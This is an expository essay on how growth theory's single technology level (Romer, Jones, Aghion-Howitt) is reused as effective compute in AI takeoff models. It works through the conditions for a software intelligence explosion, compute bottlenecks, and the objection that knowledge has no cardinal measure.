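# The technology level in growth theory as a model for effective compute in AI takeoff

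## How growth theory turns technology into one number

In growth theory, the technology level is a single number, usually written A, that represents all the productive ideas in an economy. When A is higher, people can produce more with the same labour and machinery, and A grows when people do research. Forecasters of AI takeoff, a period in which AI systems greatly speed up the development of better AI systems, have borrowed this number and the equation for its growth, replacing technology with the quality of AI software. They often use effective compute, which is training compute (the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model) multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If researchers find a method that reaches the same performance with half the operations, algorithmic efficiency doubles, and so does the effective compute of anyone who keeps the same hardware running. Effective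 compute puts very different improvements, such as cleaner data and a new network architecture, on a single scale. Economists had already combined technologies as different as tractors and vaccines into one number, so a reader can look up the assumptions they needed and check whether AI research meets them.

Chess software provides a simple example of algorithmic efficiency. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) measured the progress of the open-source chess engine Stockfish from 2013 to 2024 by how much less computing each newer version needed to play as well as an older one. This measure combines many small code changes, and a large one in 2020 when the developers added neural networks, into a single factor.

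### Production functions and non-rival ideas

A production function gives the amount of output for any amounts of the inputs. Most inputs, such as a lathe or an hour of a machinist's time, are rival, which means that while one firm uses them, no other firm can. Ideas are non-rival, since a thousand factories can follow the same blueprint at once. The economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this property. His paper *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) contrasts a design with the ability to add. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, while copying a finished design costs almost nothing compared with creating it.

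His example is a maker of hard disks. The firm spends 10,000 engineering hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, builds a $10 million factory and hires 100 workers. It makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (The paper gives 2 trillion megabytes, evidently a slip for bytes.) To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If it had instead spent 20,000 hours designing a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make, doubling the factories and workers as well would let it produce 6 million megabytes a year, three times the original amount.

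The production function F(A, X) gives output from ideas, A, and rival inputs, X. Doubling X alone doubles output, so F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X). If more ideas raise output, doubling A as well must more than double output: F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X). Economists call this increasing returns to scale. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) draws the same conclusion from non-rivalry and devotes the chapter to what it means for growth. Increasing returns matter because a worker's output depends on the amount of machinery per worker and the total number of ideas.

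The rest of the argument needs two more terms. The growth rate of a quantity is its change per year divided by its level, so a quantity that grows at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years whatever size it starts from. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that a one percent change in another brings about. Both are easy to read off the production function that growth economists use most:

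Y = K^α (AL)^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), and L is labour. The elasticity of output with respect to capital is α, a number between 0 and 1, so one percent more capital gives α percent more output. The technology level A multiplies L, so doubling A has the same effect as doubling the workforce. The growth rate of output is α times the growth rate of capital, plus (1−α) times the sum of the growth rates of A and L. In the long run, capital grows about as fast as output because people save part of what they produce. If the two grow at the same rate, the formula implies that output per worker grows at the same rate as A.

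### From a list of designs to a count

Earlier growth models simply assumed an A. Romer derived one. In his model, final output comes from labour and from many types of machine, and firms can build a type only after someone has designed it. If A designs exist so far, and firms use x(i) machines of type i, then in a simplified form

Y = L^(1−α) × [x(1)^α + x(2)^α + … + x(A)^α]

Romer's original version also includes skilled labour, which has its own exponent, and a parameter for the cost of a machine, but neither affects the point.

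Because α is below 1, every type of machine has diminishing returns: the hundredth truck adds less than the tenth. Suppose that each machine costs one unit of capital, so that all the x(i) add up to K. If firms had 30 trucks and only 10 lathes, they could raise output by building fewer trucks and more lathes, since the two types enter the formula in the same way. They stop gaining from such switches only when every type has the same share of the capital, K/A. The sum in the brackets then has A identical terms:

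A × (K/A)^α = A^(1−α) K^α

Multiplying by L^(1−α) gives Y = K^α (AL)^(1−α), the standard production function. The designs enter it only through their number, A. Romer can therefore write that there is no conceptual problem in measuring A, which is "a count of the number of designs".

For example, if α = 1/2, K = 100 and L = 100, then with 4 designs each type gets 25 units of capital, each term in the sum is √25 = 5, the sum is 20, and output is 10 × 20 = 200. With 16 designs, each type gets 6.25 units, each term is 2.5, the sum is 40, and output is 400. The economy produces twice as much with the same workers and capital because it spreads the capital over more types, which reduces the effect of diminishing returns in each.

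This depends on how the types of machine combine. In the older models all capital goods were perfect substitutes, so an extra dollar's worth of trucks changed the productivity of computers as much as an extra dollar's worth of computers did. In Romer's formula an extra truck has no effect on how much an extra computer adds to output. He mentions pairs that fit neither pattern (trucks and trains are close substitutes, computers and communications networks are complements) and leaves them to later work. He also concedes that in practice nobody can say exactly what counts as a new design rather than a copy of an old one. He settles this artificially with a formula in which no new good is ever a close substitute for an old one. As a result, nothing in the model becomes obsolete, which he admits is unrealistic.

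### Designs of unequal worth

An obvious complaint is that ideas are not equal. The transistor and a slightly better bottle cap would each add 1 to Romer's count. This turns out to be much less damaging than it looks. Give every design a fixed quality weight q(i), so that the sum becomes

q(1)x(1)^α + q(2)x(2)^α + … + q(A)x(A)^α

Firms now want more machines of the better types. They shift capital until one more unit adds the same amount everywhere, that is, until q(i)x(i)^(α−1) is equal for all i. Solving for x(i) shows that each type gets capital in proportion to q(i)^(1/(1−α)). (Patents do not upset this. Every patent holder faces the same elasticity of demand and so charges the same markup, which leaves the proportions alone.) Now write

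Q = q(1)^(1/(1−α)) + q(2)^(1/(1−α)) + … + q(A)^(1/(1−α))

so that x(i) = K q(i)^(1/(1−α)) / Q. Substituting this back into the weighted sum gives K^α Q^(1−α), and output is

Y = K^α (QL)^(1−α)

This is the same production function with Q where A used to be. If all the weights are 1, Q is just the count.

With α = 1/2 the exponent 1/(1−α) is 2, so each design contributes the square of its weight. If an economy has four designs of weight 1, Q is 4. Adding a design of weight 3 raises Q to 13, the same increase as adding nine designs of weight 1. The technology level is therefore a weighted count of designs, and a reader can calculate output from Q, K and L without knowing the individual designs. Two countries with the same Q would produce the same output from the same capital and labour, even if they had no designs in common. So the variety of ideas is, by itself, a weak objection to representing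 technology with a single number, A.

The index fails when a design's weight changes with the other inputs. For example, suppose two countries have one design each, with α = 1/2 and L = 100 as before. The first country's design always has weight 3. The second country's design suits large installations, so its weight is 1 when K = 100 and 5 when K = 10,000.

| Capital | Output with the first design | Output with the second design |
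|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |

The first country has the higher technology level when there is little capital, and the second does when there is a lot, so no pair of fixed numbers can match both rows. Giving each country a single number requires what economists call separability, which means that whether one set of ideas is better than another doesn't depend on the amounts of the other inputs. Effective compute requires a similar condition, with training compute in place of capital. Because effective compute is a product, A × T, a method must be worth the same multiple of training compute in a small training run as in a huge one.

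When ideas complement each other, any given set of designs still has a single Q, which enters the production function in the same way as long as the weights do not change with K or L. But Q can no longer be divided into separate contributions from each invention, because the value of an idea depends on which ideas came before it. For example, a computer design may have a higher weight once somebody has designed a network.

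### Quality steps

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt reached a one-number technology level by another route in a paper of 1992. Their economy does not collect more and more types of machine. It has one place to fill, and each innovation fills it with a version that is better than the last by a fixed factor, γ. After k innovations,

A = A₀ γ^k

where A₀ is the starting level. The old version goes out of use as soon as the new one arrives, so that the obsolescence missing from Romer's model becomes the main event. Economists call models of this type Schumpeterian, after Joseph Schumpeter, who described capitalism as a process of creative destruction.

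Both models end with a single A in the production function, but one more idea adds 1 to A in Romer's model and multiplies A by γ in the quality model. Take an economy with A = 1,000 that grows at 2% a year. In Romer's model, inventors produce 20 designs this year, and by the time A reaches 2,000 they must produce 40 a year to sustain the same growth. In the quality model with 10% steps, one innovation about every 4.8 years is enough indefinitely. The same path of A therefore implies a rising output of ideas in Romer's model and a constant one in the quality model, so inventors appear to become more productive only in the first. The quality model depends just as much on a strong assumption, which is that every step is the same percentage improvement, however many steps people have already taken.

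### Romer's growth equation

A production function gives output for a known A. The other half of the theory is the rule for how A rises. Let E be research effort, for example the number of researchers. Romer's equation is

dA/dt = δEA

where δ is a constant for how productive researchers are. Divide by A and the growth rate of technology is δE. A constant number of researchers produces constant growth for ever, and twice as many researchers produce twice the growth.

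A appears on the right-hand side because ideas help people find other ideas. Romer compares an engineer of his own day with one who worked a hundred years earlier and had as many years of education. The later engineer gets more done because she can draw on everything people discovered in between. An inventor who patents a widget can stop others from making it, but not from reading the patent and learning something useful for another product. So each design has two uses, one in production and one in research. Romer measures both with the same number. This is a further assumption when designs differ, because the right weight for a design's contribution to output may not be right for its contribution to later discoveries, though it seems harmless when designs are equal.

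Romer acknowledged how much his model depends on the exponent of A being exactly 1, writing that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". If research productivity rose less than in proportion to A, skilled people would move from research into manufacturing as A increased, and growth would slow. He thought that whether research opportunities were petering out was an empirical question that this kind of theory could not resolve, and he saw no evidence in recent history that they were. He added that what happens at extremely high values of A matters little for his main question, which was how other variables affect growth.

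The last remark is fair for small departures from linearity. Suppose that effort is constant, that growth starts at 2% a year, and that each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 7%. Growth then takes 500 years to fall by half. If each doubling of A raised the growth rate by 7% instead, A would go to infinity after 500 years. Despite these different long-run outcomes, an observer would have trouble telling either case from Romer's over a few decades. With large departures, the difference would be visible within a working life.

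### Jones's objection and amendment

Charles Jones argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that the record of the industrialised economies conflicts with the "scale effect", the prediction that more research means faster growth. His *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002) reports that the share of American workers who did research tripled between 1950 and 1993. The linear equation implies that growth should have at least tripled too, and risen even more given the larger workforce. In the same paper's figures, output per person grew by only 1.95% a year from 1950 to 1994, compared with 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929.

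The objection also applies to the quality model of Aghion and Howitt, which has the same property, as Gray and Grimaud (2024) note in *Inter-Sectoral Knowledge Diffusion and Scale Effects in Schumpeterian Growth Models*. They also point to a theoretical difficulty, which is that if population grows at a constant rate, the growth rate per head itself rises exponentially. With 1% population growth and a constant share of people in research, 2% growth would become 4% after 70 years and 8% after 140. Romer insisted that his scale variable is human capital and not the number of people, but that distinction does not help him much here, because education and research both expanded over the period.

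Jones kept Romer's framework and loosened the equation. In the notation that fits the AI literature best, it reads

dA/dt = δ E^λ A^(1−β)

or, in terms of the growth rate,

(dA/dt)/A = δ E^λ A^(−β)

Many papers write φ for 1−β. Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI use β and point out that Romer's equation is the special case λ = 1, β = 0.

The parameter λ is the percentage by which the pace of discovery rises when research effort rises by one percent. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. With λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers make discoveries only twice as fast.

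The parameter β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. It is the percentage by which A's growth rate falls when A rises by one percent and effort stays the same. Old ideas can still be useful to researchers when β is positive.

| β | Amount added to A per year | Growth rate of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Romer) | doubles | unchanged |
| 0.5 | rises by 41% | falls by 29% |
| 1 | unchanged | falls by 50% |
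| 3.1 | falls by 77% | falls by 88% |

For any β between 0 and 1, researchers benefit from their predecessors' work and add more to A each year than those predecessors did, but A's percentage growth rate still falls. Only when β is above 1 does a larger stock of ideas make the next absolute addition smaller.

### Growth in the long run

Suppose now that research effort grows at a steady rate n. The growth rate of A is δE^λ A^(−β). The factor E^λ rises at the rate λn, and the factor A^(−β) falls at β times the growth rate of A. Call that growth rate g. It can stay constant only if the two movements cancel, so that λn = βg, or

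g = λn/β

The growth rate of A moves towards λn/β from either side. If A is growing faster than this, ideas get harder to find faster than research effort expands, so growth slows. If A is growing more slowly, growth picks up.

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, written r, and long-run growth is r × n. On the long-run path, each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies A by 2^r, so A quadruples if r is 2 and rises by 41% if r is 1/2.

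For a worked example one needs a value of r. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, take about 0.32 for American productivity from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, and regard this as perhaps the best estimate available. Let λ be 1, so that β is 3.125, and let research effort grow by 4% a year, a figure chosen for illustration. Then

g = 0.32 × 4% = 1.28% a year

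and productivity doubles every 54 years, during which research effort has to become almost nine times as large. Productivity in this estimate multiplies all the inputs together, and so corresponds to A^(1−α) in the production function above. With α = 1/3, output per worker grows one and a half times as fast, by 1.9% a year.

Suppose a government doubles the number of researchers overnight. Romer's equation gives steady growth of 1.28% only if the number of researchers is constant, so assume it is constant before and after the doubling. Growth would then rise to 2.56% and stay there. After 50 years productivity would be 90% higher than without the policy, and the gap would keep widening. Under Jones's equation, with the number of researchers growing at 4% a year before and after the doubling, growth would also jump to 2.56% but then fall back towards 1.28%. Productivity would be 22% higher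 than without the policy after 50 years and would never get more than 25% ahead. If the number of researchers instead stopped growing, growth under Jones's equation would halve within 25 years and fall to a quarter of its old rate after 75. Productivity would keep rising forever, but its growth rate would approach zero.

Long-run data constrain r more tightly than they constrain λ and β separately. The pair λ = 0.32, β = 1 gives the same r as the first pair, the same long-run growth and the same eventual 25% gain from doubling the number of researchers. But growth initially rises much less, from 1.28% to only 1.6%, and productivity takes longer to reach its new path. Erdil and colleagues cite two meta-analyses that fit a pair like this better than the first, with only weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas and fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs. The fitted values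 are less reliable than the algebra. Erdil and colleagues warn that in many datasets no measure of research effort significantly improves the equation's fit, so one cannot even reject λ = 0.

Under Jones's amendment, a research subsidy changes the level of A but not its long-run growth rate, which Gray and Grimaud call the major drawback of the approach. They work in a rival tradition that keeps β = 0 within each product line and removes the scale effect by letting a larger population spread its researchers over more products. Economists still disagree about which of the two the evidence supports.

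The growth rate of research effort, n, can exceed population growth for some decades, because a rising share of people take up research. That share cannot pass 100%, and Jones concluded from the rise in education and research that the American economy was far from its long-run path. If research effort grew only as fast as a population expanding by 1% a year, the same r of 0.32 would give annual productivity growth of 0.32% and growth in output per worker of about 0.5%, a quarter of the twentieth-century American rate. With a constant population the long-run rate is zero, because when β is positive in Jones's equation, sustained growth in A requires a growing number of researchers, and in his model they come from population growth.

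## How AI takeoff models reuse the growth equation

Models of AI takeoff apply Jones's equation to AI software. In these models, A stands for the software's quality or efficiency, and AI systems do some or all of the research. When the software improves, a company can run more of these systems, or better ones, on the chips it already has, and their research then improves the software further. If this loop makes AI progress accelerate while hardware and human labour stay fixed, forecasters call it a software intelligence explosion.

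A now multiplies training compute, affects how hard the next improvement is to find, and multiplies the number of automated researchers. The first two uses have precedents in growth theory, since Romer's A was already used in both production and research. The third has no counterpart in Jones's model, because its researchers come from population growth.

### Software as a multiplier of compute

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. He wrote the report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. He assumes that some amount of training compute, probably a very large one, would have been enough to build AI that can do every cognitive task with the methods of 2020. Better software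 merely lowers that amount. A is therefore a measure of training efficiency, and three quantities multiply:

effective compute of the largest training run = A × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute is the product of software efficiency, computing power per dollar and spending, so their growth rates add up. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all the tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. That is a gap of four orders of magnitude, though he finds anything from one to eight plausible. Software that is ten times better, chips that are ten times cheaper and a hundredfold increase in spending would together close a gap of four. If people kept raising their investments but never put the AI systems to work, effective compute would grow roughly threefold a year, or about half an order of magnitude, and would cross the gap in eight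 years, he estimates in a simple calculation.

Davidson then simulated what happens when people do put the systems to work. The core of his Full Takeoff Model is three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists the inputs to each as capital, labour, effective compute, a level of automation and total factor productivity. It uses the letter A for the level of automation, not for technology. As the largest training run grows, AI systems can take over more tasks, and effective compute replaces people in them. Tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back the rest. A higher technology level therefore speeds up research in this model too, but only as far as these bottlenecks allow.

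With Davidson's best-guess inputs, the loop shortens the time needed to cross the gap from about 12 years without AI automation to about 5 with it. When he ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges he considered plausible, the median fell to about three years. A tenth of the runs took less than 0.8 years and a tenth took more than 12.5. The median is lower partly because the gap cannot be very wide if AI that can do everything takes little compute to build. The *Description* reports a median of 3.6 years, which suggests that the two documents use different runs.

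Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) kept Davidson's gap and placed it in a larger model of the economy, in which a planner divides output between consumption and several kinds of investment. Its software efficiency variable, S, is the number of effective operations that one actual operation is worth. S plays the role of A in the growth equation. It multiplies all the computing power that society has, whether developers use it to train new models or to run existing ones (inference). Training and inference efficiency therefore always rise in the same proportion in *GATE*.

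Software improvements also spread faster than hardware improvements. A better algorithm raises the effective compute of every chip already in a data centre, while a better chip design helps only when somebody buys the new chips. Later work concentrated on software partly because a company could apply a software improvement to its own research almost at once, without waiting years for factories.

### Software as the thing that research improves

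*GATE* has a version of Jones's equation for software and another for hardware. The one for software reads

(dS/dt)/S = θ S^(−φ) I^λ

where I is the money spent on software research and θ is a constant. Here φ has the role of β, not of 1−β as in many other papers. The defence of the borrowing in *GATE* is brief: economists first used the equation for the productivity of whole economies, but it is flexible enough for particular technologies, and they have since applied it to several.

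If β is 1 and a team took six months to double the efficiency of its software, the same team needs a year to double it again and two years for the doubling after that. It can keep doubling efficiency every six months only if its research effort grows.

Jones's equation has no upper limit on A, but software probably has one, since some algorithms already run as fast as mathematics allows. *GATE* therefore multiplies the growth rate by a factor that starts at 1 and falls to 0 as S approaches a ceiling. If the ceiling is a millionfold improvement, the factor is one half when software is a thousand times better.

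A higher S in *GATE* lets AI automate more work, which raises output, and the planner can spend part of the extra output on research. It does not directly add AI researchers, because research effort in *GATE* is an amount of money. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes both Davidson's model and *GATE* as if the share of automated research tasks determined how much research gets done. That description fits Davidson's model better than it fits the equation above.

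*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further. It uses the same growth equation for algorithms but counts only the compute that developers spend on experiments as research effort. The paper justifies this choice partly by its simplicity and notes that it rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption, since better software doesn't increase the compute available for experiments. A forecaster can therefore use Jones's equation, with A multiplying training compute, without assuming that A also multiplies researchers.

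### Software as a multiplier of researchers

The assumption that makes an explosion possible is that research effort rises in proportion to A:

E = kA

where k is a constant. Suppose AI systems do all the research and one automated researcher needs a fixed amount of effective compute. A company whose chips can run 20 million of them can run 40 million once its software needs half as many operations for the same work. The figure of 20 million is not arbitrary. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of words that a language model produces) a day, and that a day of a researcher's work takes a model about 500,000. They allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction, and they assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

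Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds the idea in earlier work by the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff, from 1985, and Hans Moravec, from around 2000, who modelled AI labour speeding up the improvement of computer hardware. In economics, Michael Kremer published a similar model of long-run human history in 1993, in which better technology supported more people and more people produced more technology. Jones also suggested that technology had allowed the population to grow, but his equation treats population growth as a fixed number set outside the model. The AI models bring back a feedback loop like Kremer's, but theirs could run much faster because copying software takes less time than raising children.

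Two papers from 2025 focus on the loop. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that once AI systems can do all AI research, the returns to research might be high enough for progress to accelerate. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden then simulated how far and how fast this acceleration would go. Their software variable covers every source of progress except additional compute, including algorithms, data, fine-tuning and the programs built around a model. It represents overall software quality, but they measure it in units of training efficiency and set cognitive labour proportional to it.

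### The condition for an explosion

Chan and colleagues give the simplest derivation, in which AI does all the research and compute and data are never scarce. Start with the growth equation:

dA/dt = δ E^λ A^(1−β)

Replace E by kA:

dA/dt = δ k^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and divide by A:

(dA/dt)/A = δ k^λ A^(λ−β)

Everything on the right-hand side is constant except A. If λ is greater than β, the exponent λ−β is positive and the growth rate rises as A rises. If λ equals β, A grows exponentially, and if λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Since the returns to research r are λ/β, the growth rate rises when r > 1.

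The long-run formula from Jones's model gives the same result. In that formula, A grows at r times the growth rate of research effort. When effort is proportional to A, the two growth rates are equal, so steady growth would require g = r × g, which holds only if r is exactly 1. An r of 0.32 gives slow but steady growth in Jones's economy for as long as the population grows, but in a fully automated laboratory with fixed hardware, the same r makes the growth rate of A fall over time. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, for example, each doubling of A takes 41% longer than the one before.

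For their worked example, Chan and colleagues average the central estimates for three subfields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, an estimate of how long training efficiency has recently taken to double through software alone.

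| Doublings so far | A compared with the start | Length of the latest doubling (months) | Total time (months) | Growth rate compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.5 | 14.0 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.9 | 16.0 | 6.6 |
| 9 | 512 | 0.5 | 17.2 | 11.4 |

The growth rate passes ten times its original value during the ninth doubling, after about 17 months. Progress that took a year at the original rate would then take about five weeks.

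If one continues the table, the infinitely many remaining doublings all fit into less than two months, and A becomes infinite about 19 months after the start. Chan and colleagues say this cannot happen, because researchers must solve some problems one after another and hardware speed is limited. They add that economists have tested such equations on growth of a few percent a year.

Ord attributes the infinity to the choice of equation. If dA/dt is proportional to a power of A, then A reaches infinity in finite time for every power above 1. If dA/dt is instead proportional to A × log(A), growth is still faster than exponential, but A stays finite at every date. The two cases might be hard to tell apart from only part of the curve. Ord also considers the generation time, which is the time from one AI system to the successor it helps to build. A cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the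 generation time shrinks towards zero, and a long training run sets a minimum for it.

The value of λ in the example is also strange, since duplicated work should keep it at or below 1. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make discoveries 2.6 times as fast. The condition for an explosion depends only on the ratio of λ to β, but the timing also depends on their individual values. If λ is 1 and β is 0.72, r is the same as in the example, and the growth rate takes about 23 months to increase tenfold. If λ is 0.3 and r is unchanged, the same increase takes about six years and requires software to become roughly a trillion times better.

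An exponent near 0.3 is not far-fetched. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Cognitive labour rises 900-fold, and their median guess is that software progress becomes 8 times as fast, which is what the growth equation gives if the exponent on labour is about 0.3. With an exponent of 1.40 the same company would speed up more than 10,000-fold. (Their simulation sets the initial jump and the later diminishing returns separately, so it doesn't depend on one exponent holding throughout.)

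Forethought also assumes a limit to how far software can improve. Each time software doubles, they subtract a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero at the limit. Their median for r at the start is 1.2, and they put the limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point. If the limit is 10 orders of magnitude up, or 33 doublings, r drops below 1 after five or six doublings, when software is nearly 50 times better. Progress then slows down, though it may still be much faster than before the automation. Forethought puts the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60%, and more than ten years at about 20%. These are years of total progress at recent rates. They assume software supplied half of that progress, so three years of total progress correspond to six years of software progress.

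### How many researchers a better model is worth

Whether E = kA is reasonable depends on what A measures, and Chan and colleagues consider two cases. In one, all progress is in inference efficiency, meaning that developers find ways to run a system of given ability with less compute. Halving the compute each copy needs doubles the number of copies that can run, so E = kA follows almost by definition.

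In the other case, all progress is in training efficiency. The developer can train a more capable system with the same chips, but this does not by itself let anyone run more systems. Keeping E = kA requires assuming that the gain in ability is worth a proportional increase in the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues call this assumption "potentially questionable".

If effective research labour is proportional to A^m instead of A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(mλ−β), and progress accelerates if mλ is greater than β. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, m has to be above 0.72. For progress to accelerate, doubling training efficiency must therefore increase effective research labour by at least 65%. If the increase is only 50%, each doubling of A takes longer than the last and there is no explosion, even though r is still about 1.4.

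The error could also go the other way. As Chan and colleagues point out, a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. If so, a gain in ability could be worth more than a proportional increase in the number of researchers, which would put m above 1. Progress could then accelerate even if r were somewhat below 1.

Davidson and Houlden quote Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold increase in effective compute might mean 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking 4 times as fast and significantly more capable. Copies and speed together account for a factor of 4,000. For labour to be proportional to software, the greater capability must make each hour of thinking worth 250 times as much. That may be true, but nobody has measured it, and it is hard to say how to measure it.

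The AI Futures Model also has a variable for software efficiency, but it treats ability separately. The AI Futures Project estimates how much each doubling of effective training compute improves AI systems' ability to judge which research to pursue. The model's result is very sensitive to this estimate. Forecasters who write E = kA make the same kind of judgement when they fix the exponent on A at 1.

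Some recent models avoid the problem by letting A measure only computational efficiency, so that AI labour equals compute multiplied by A. Ord, using a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues as his example, objects that such models describe an "efficiency explosion", or more exactly a labour explosion, in which the number of equally clever workers grows without limit. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent and would presumably do so when it was worthwhile. He thinks there is still no actual model of an intelligence explosion.

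### Research compute as a limit

Research needs experiments as well as thinking, and experiments use compute that A does not create. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, let A stand for the quality of algorithms and use it to multiply inference compute, so the number of AI researchers is A times inference compute divided by the compute that one of them needs. They add the human researchers to get total labour, L. Research effort is then a combination of L and research compute, C:

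E = F(C, L)

The outcome depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of compute to labour when the price of compute falls by one percent relative to wages. If σ is above 1, extra labour can largely make up for missing compute, for instance by choosing experiments carefully. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input caps research effort. The table gives research effort when compute stays at 1 and the two inputs have equal weight.

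| Labour | Effort if σ = 2 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 100 | 2.00 |

With σ = 1/2, adding AI researchers can at most double research effort. A software intelligence explosion would then require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. But then a fixed number of human researchers would be enough to set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. When σ is above 1, effort eventually grows in proportion to labour, and the condition is again λ > β. At σ = 1, labour enters with an exponent s between 0 and 1, and progress accelerates if sλ > β. Davidson and Houlden assume σ = 1, so the r in their simulation is sλ/β.

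Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages, and got an estimate of 2.58, which suggests that labour can replace compute. Because researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, they also estimated σ using research compute divided by training compute. Better algorithms don't change this ratio, since they raise the effective amount of both by the same factor. The second estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

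Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent one third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that fraction to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of experiments at the frontier never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices another way. This puts it below the dividing line of 1, although the standard error is too large to rule out a value of 1.

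### Why the modellers use one number

The modellers know that A combines different things. Chan and colleagues write that A should cover both efficiency (doing the same tasks with less compute or data) and capability (doing tasks that earlier systems could not do, or doing them better), but that it is unclear how A should weigh the two. They set this issue aside to continue the derivation. Epoch AI lists the use of a single dimension among the limitations of *GATE*.

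One reason to accept it is that compute predicts performance well. *GATE* cites research on scaling laws, which found that simple functions of training resources predict the performance of AI models remarkably accurately. It also cites studies which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every 9 to 16 months. If a better algorithm and a larger training run have the same effect on performance, it is natural to express one in terms of the other. Epoch AI concludes that few factors predict AI progress on a large scale as well as compute adjusted for software.

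This is good evidence for using A to multiply training compute, but much weaker evidence for the other uses of A. A scaling law relates training to performance, and it doesn't measure how many researchers a better model replaces or how hard the next algorithm will be to find. Someone could accept effective compute as a measure of AI progress and still reject E = kA.

The alternatives are also difficult to build. Epoch AI considers it infeasible at present to use separate variables for cheaper computation and new capabilities, because the relationship between the two is poorly understood. Ord says that measuring efficiency avoids the very difficult question of how to measure intelligence. With a single A, Davidson can add growth rates and divide a distance by a speed. A single A also lets Davidson and Houlden extrapolate from how much research it took to double efficiency in the past, without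 describing how AI systems would make the next improvement. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

This convenience creates a problem when modellers turn to data. Inference efficiency maps most directly onto the number of automated researchers, but Chan and colleagues note that the existing estimates of r for AI research come from training efficiency. Nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for both. The λ and β in the 17-month example therefore describe how fast researchers have reduced the compute needed for training, but applying the condition r > 1 also requires knowing how much research the resulting systems can do.

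## Whether a quantity of ideas has a unit

The returns to research, r, are the number of times the technology level A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Using r therefore requires knowing when technology has doubled. Researchers and dollars are easy to count, but it is much less obvious what twice as much technology would be. The economist Ian Steedman made this an objection to growth theory in a 2003 chapter, *On 'Measuring' Knowledge in New (Endogenous) Growth Theory*. In a mailing-list exchange with Devine, Fred Guy summarized Steedman's position as being that we can't measure knowledge or effort, so it makes no sense for economists to treat them as if they had a cardinal measure, one that gives amounts and not merely an order.

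### The objection step by step

Kurz (2006) gives a fuller version of the argument in *Über das Wachstum im Wissen vom Wissen im Wachstum*, a critical survey of how growth theorists treat knowledge. The argument starts from Romer's equation, in which A grows at the rate δE. Calculating a growth rate means dividing by the level of A, which is possible only if that level is an amount. The equation therefore makes sense only if research input and knowledge both have cardinal measures.

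The same requirement appears elsewhere in the theory. In his 1986 model, Romer assumed that each additional unit of a firm's knowledge raises its output by less than the previous one. This assumption is meaningful only if the units are the same size. Robert Lucas based his 1988 growth model on human capital. Kurz cites Steedman's point that without a cardinal measure of human capital, one cannot sensibly discuss returns to scale or marginal products (the extra output from one more unit).

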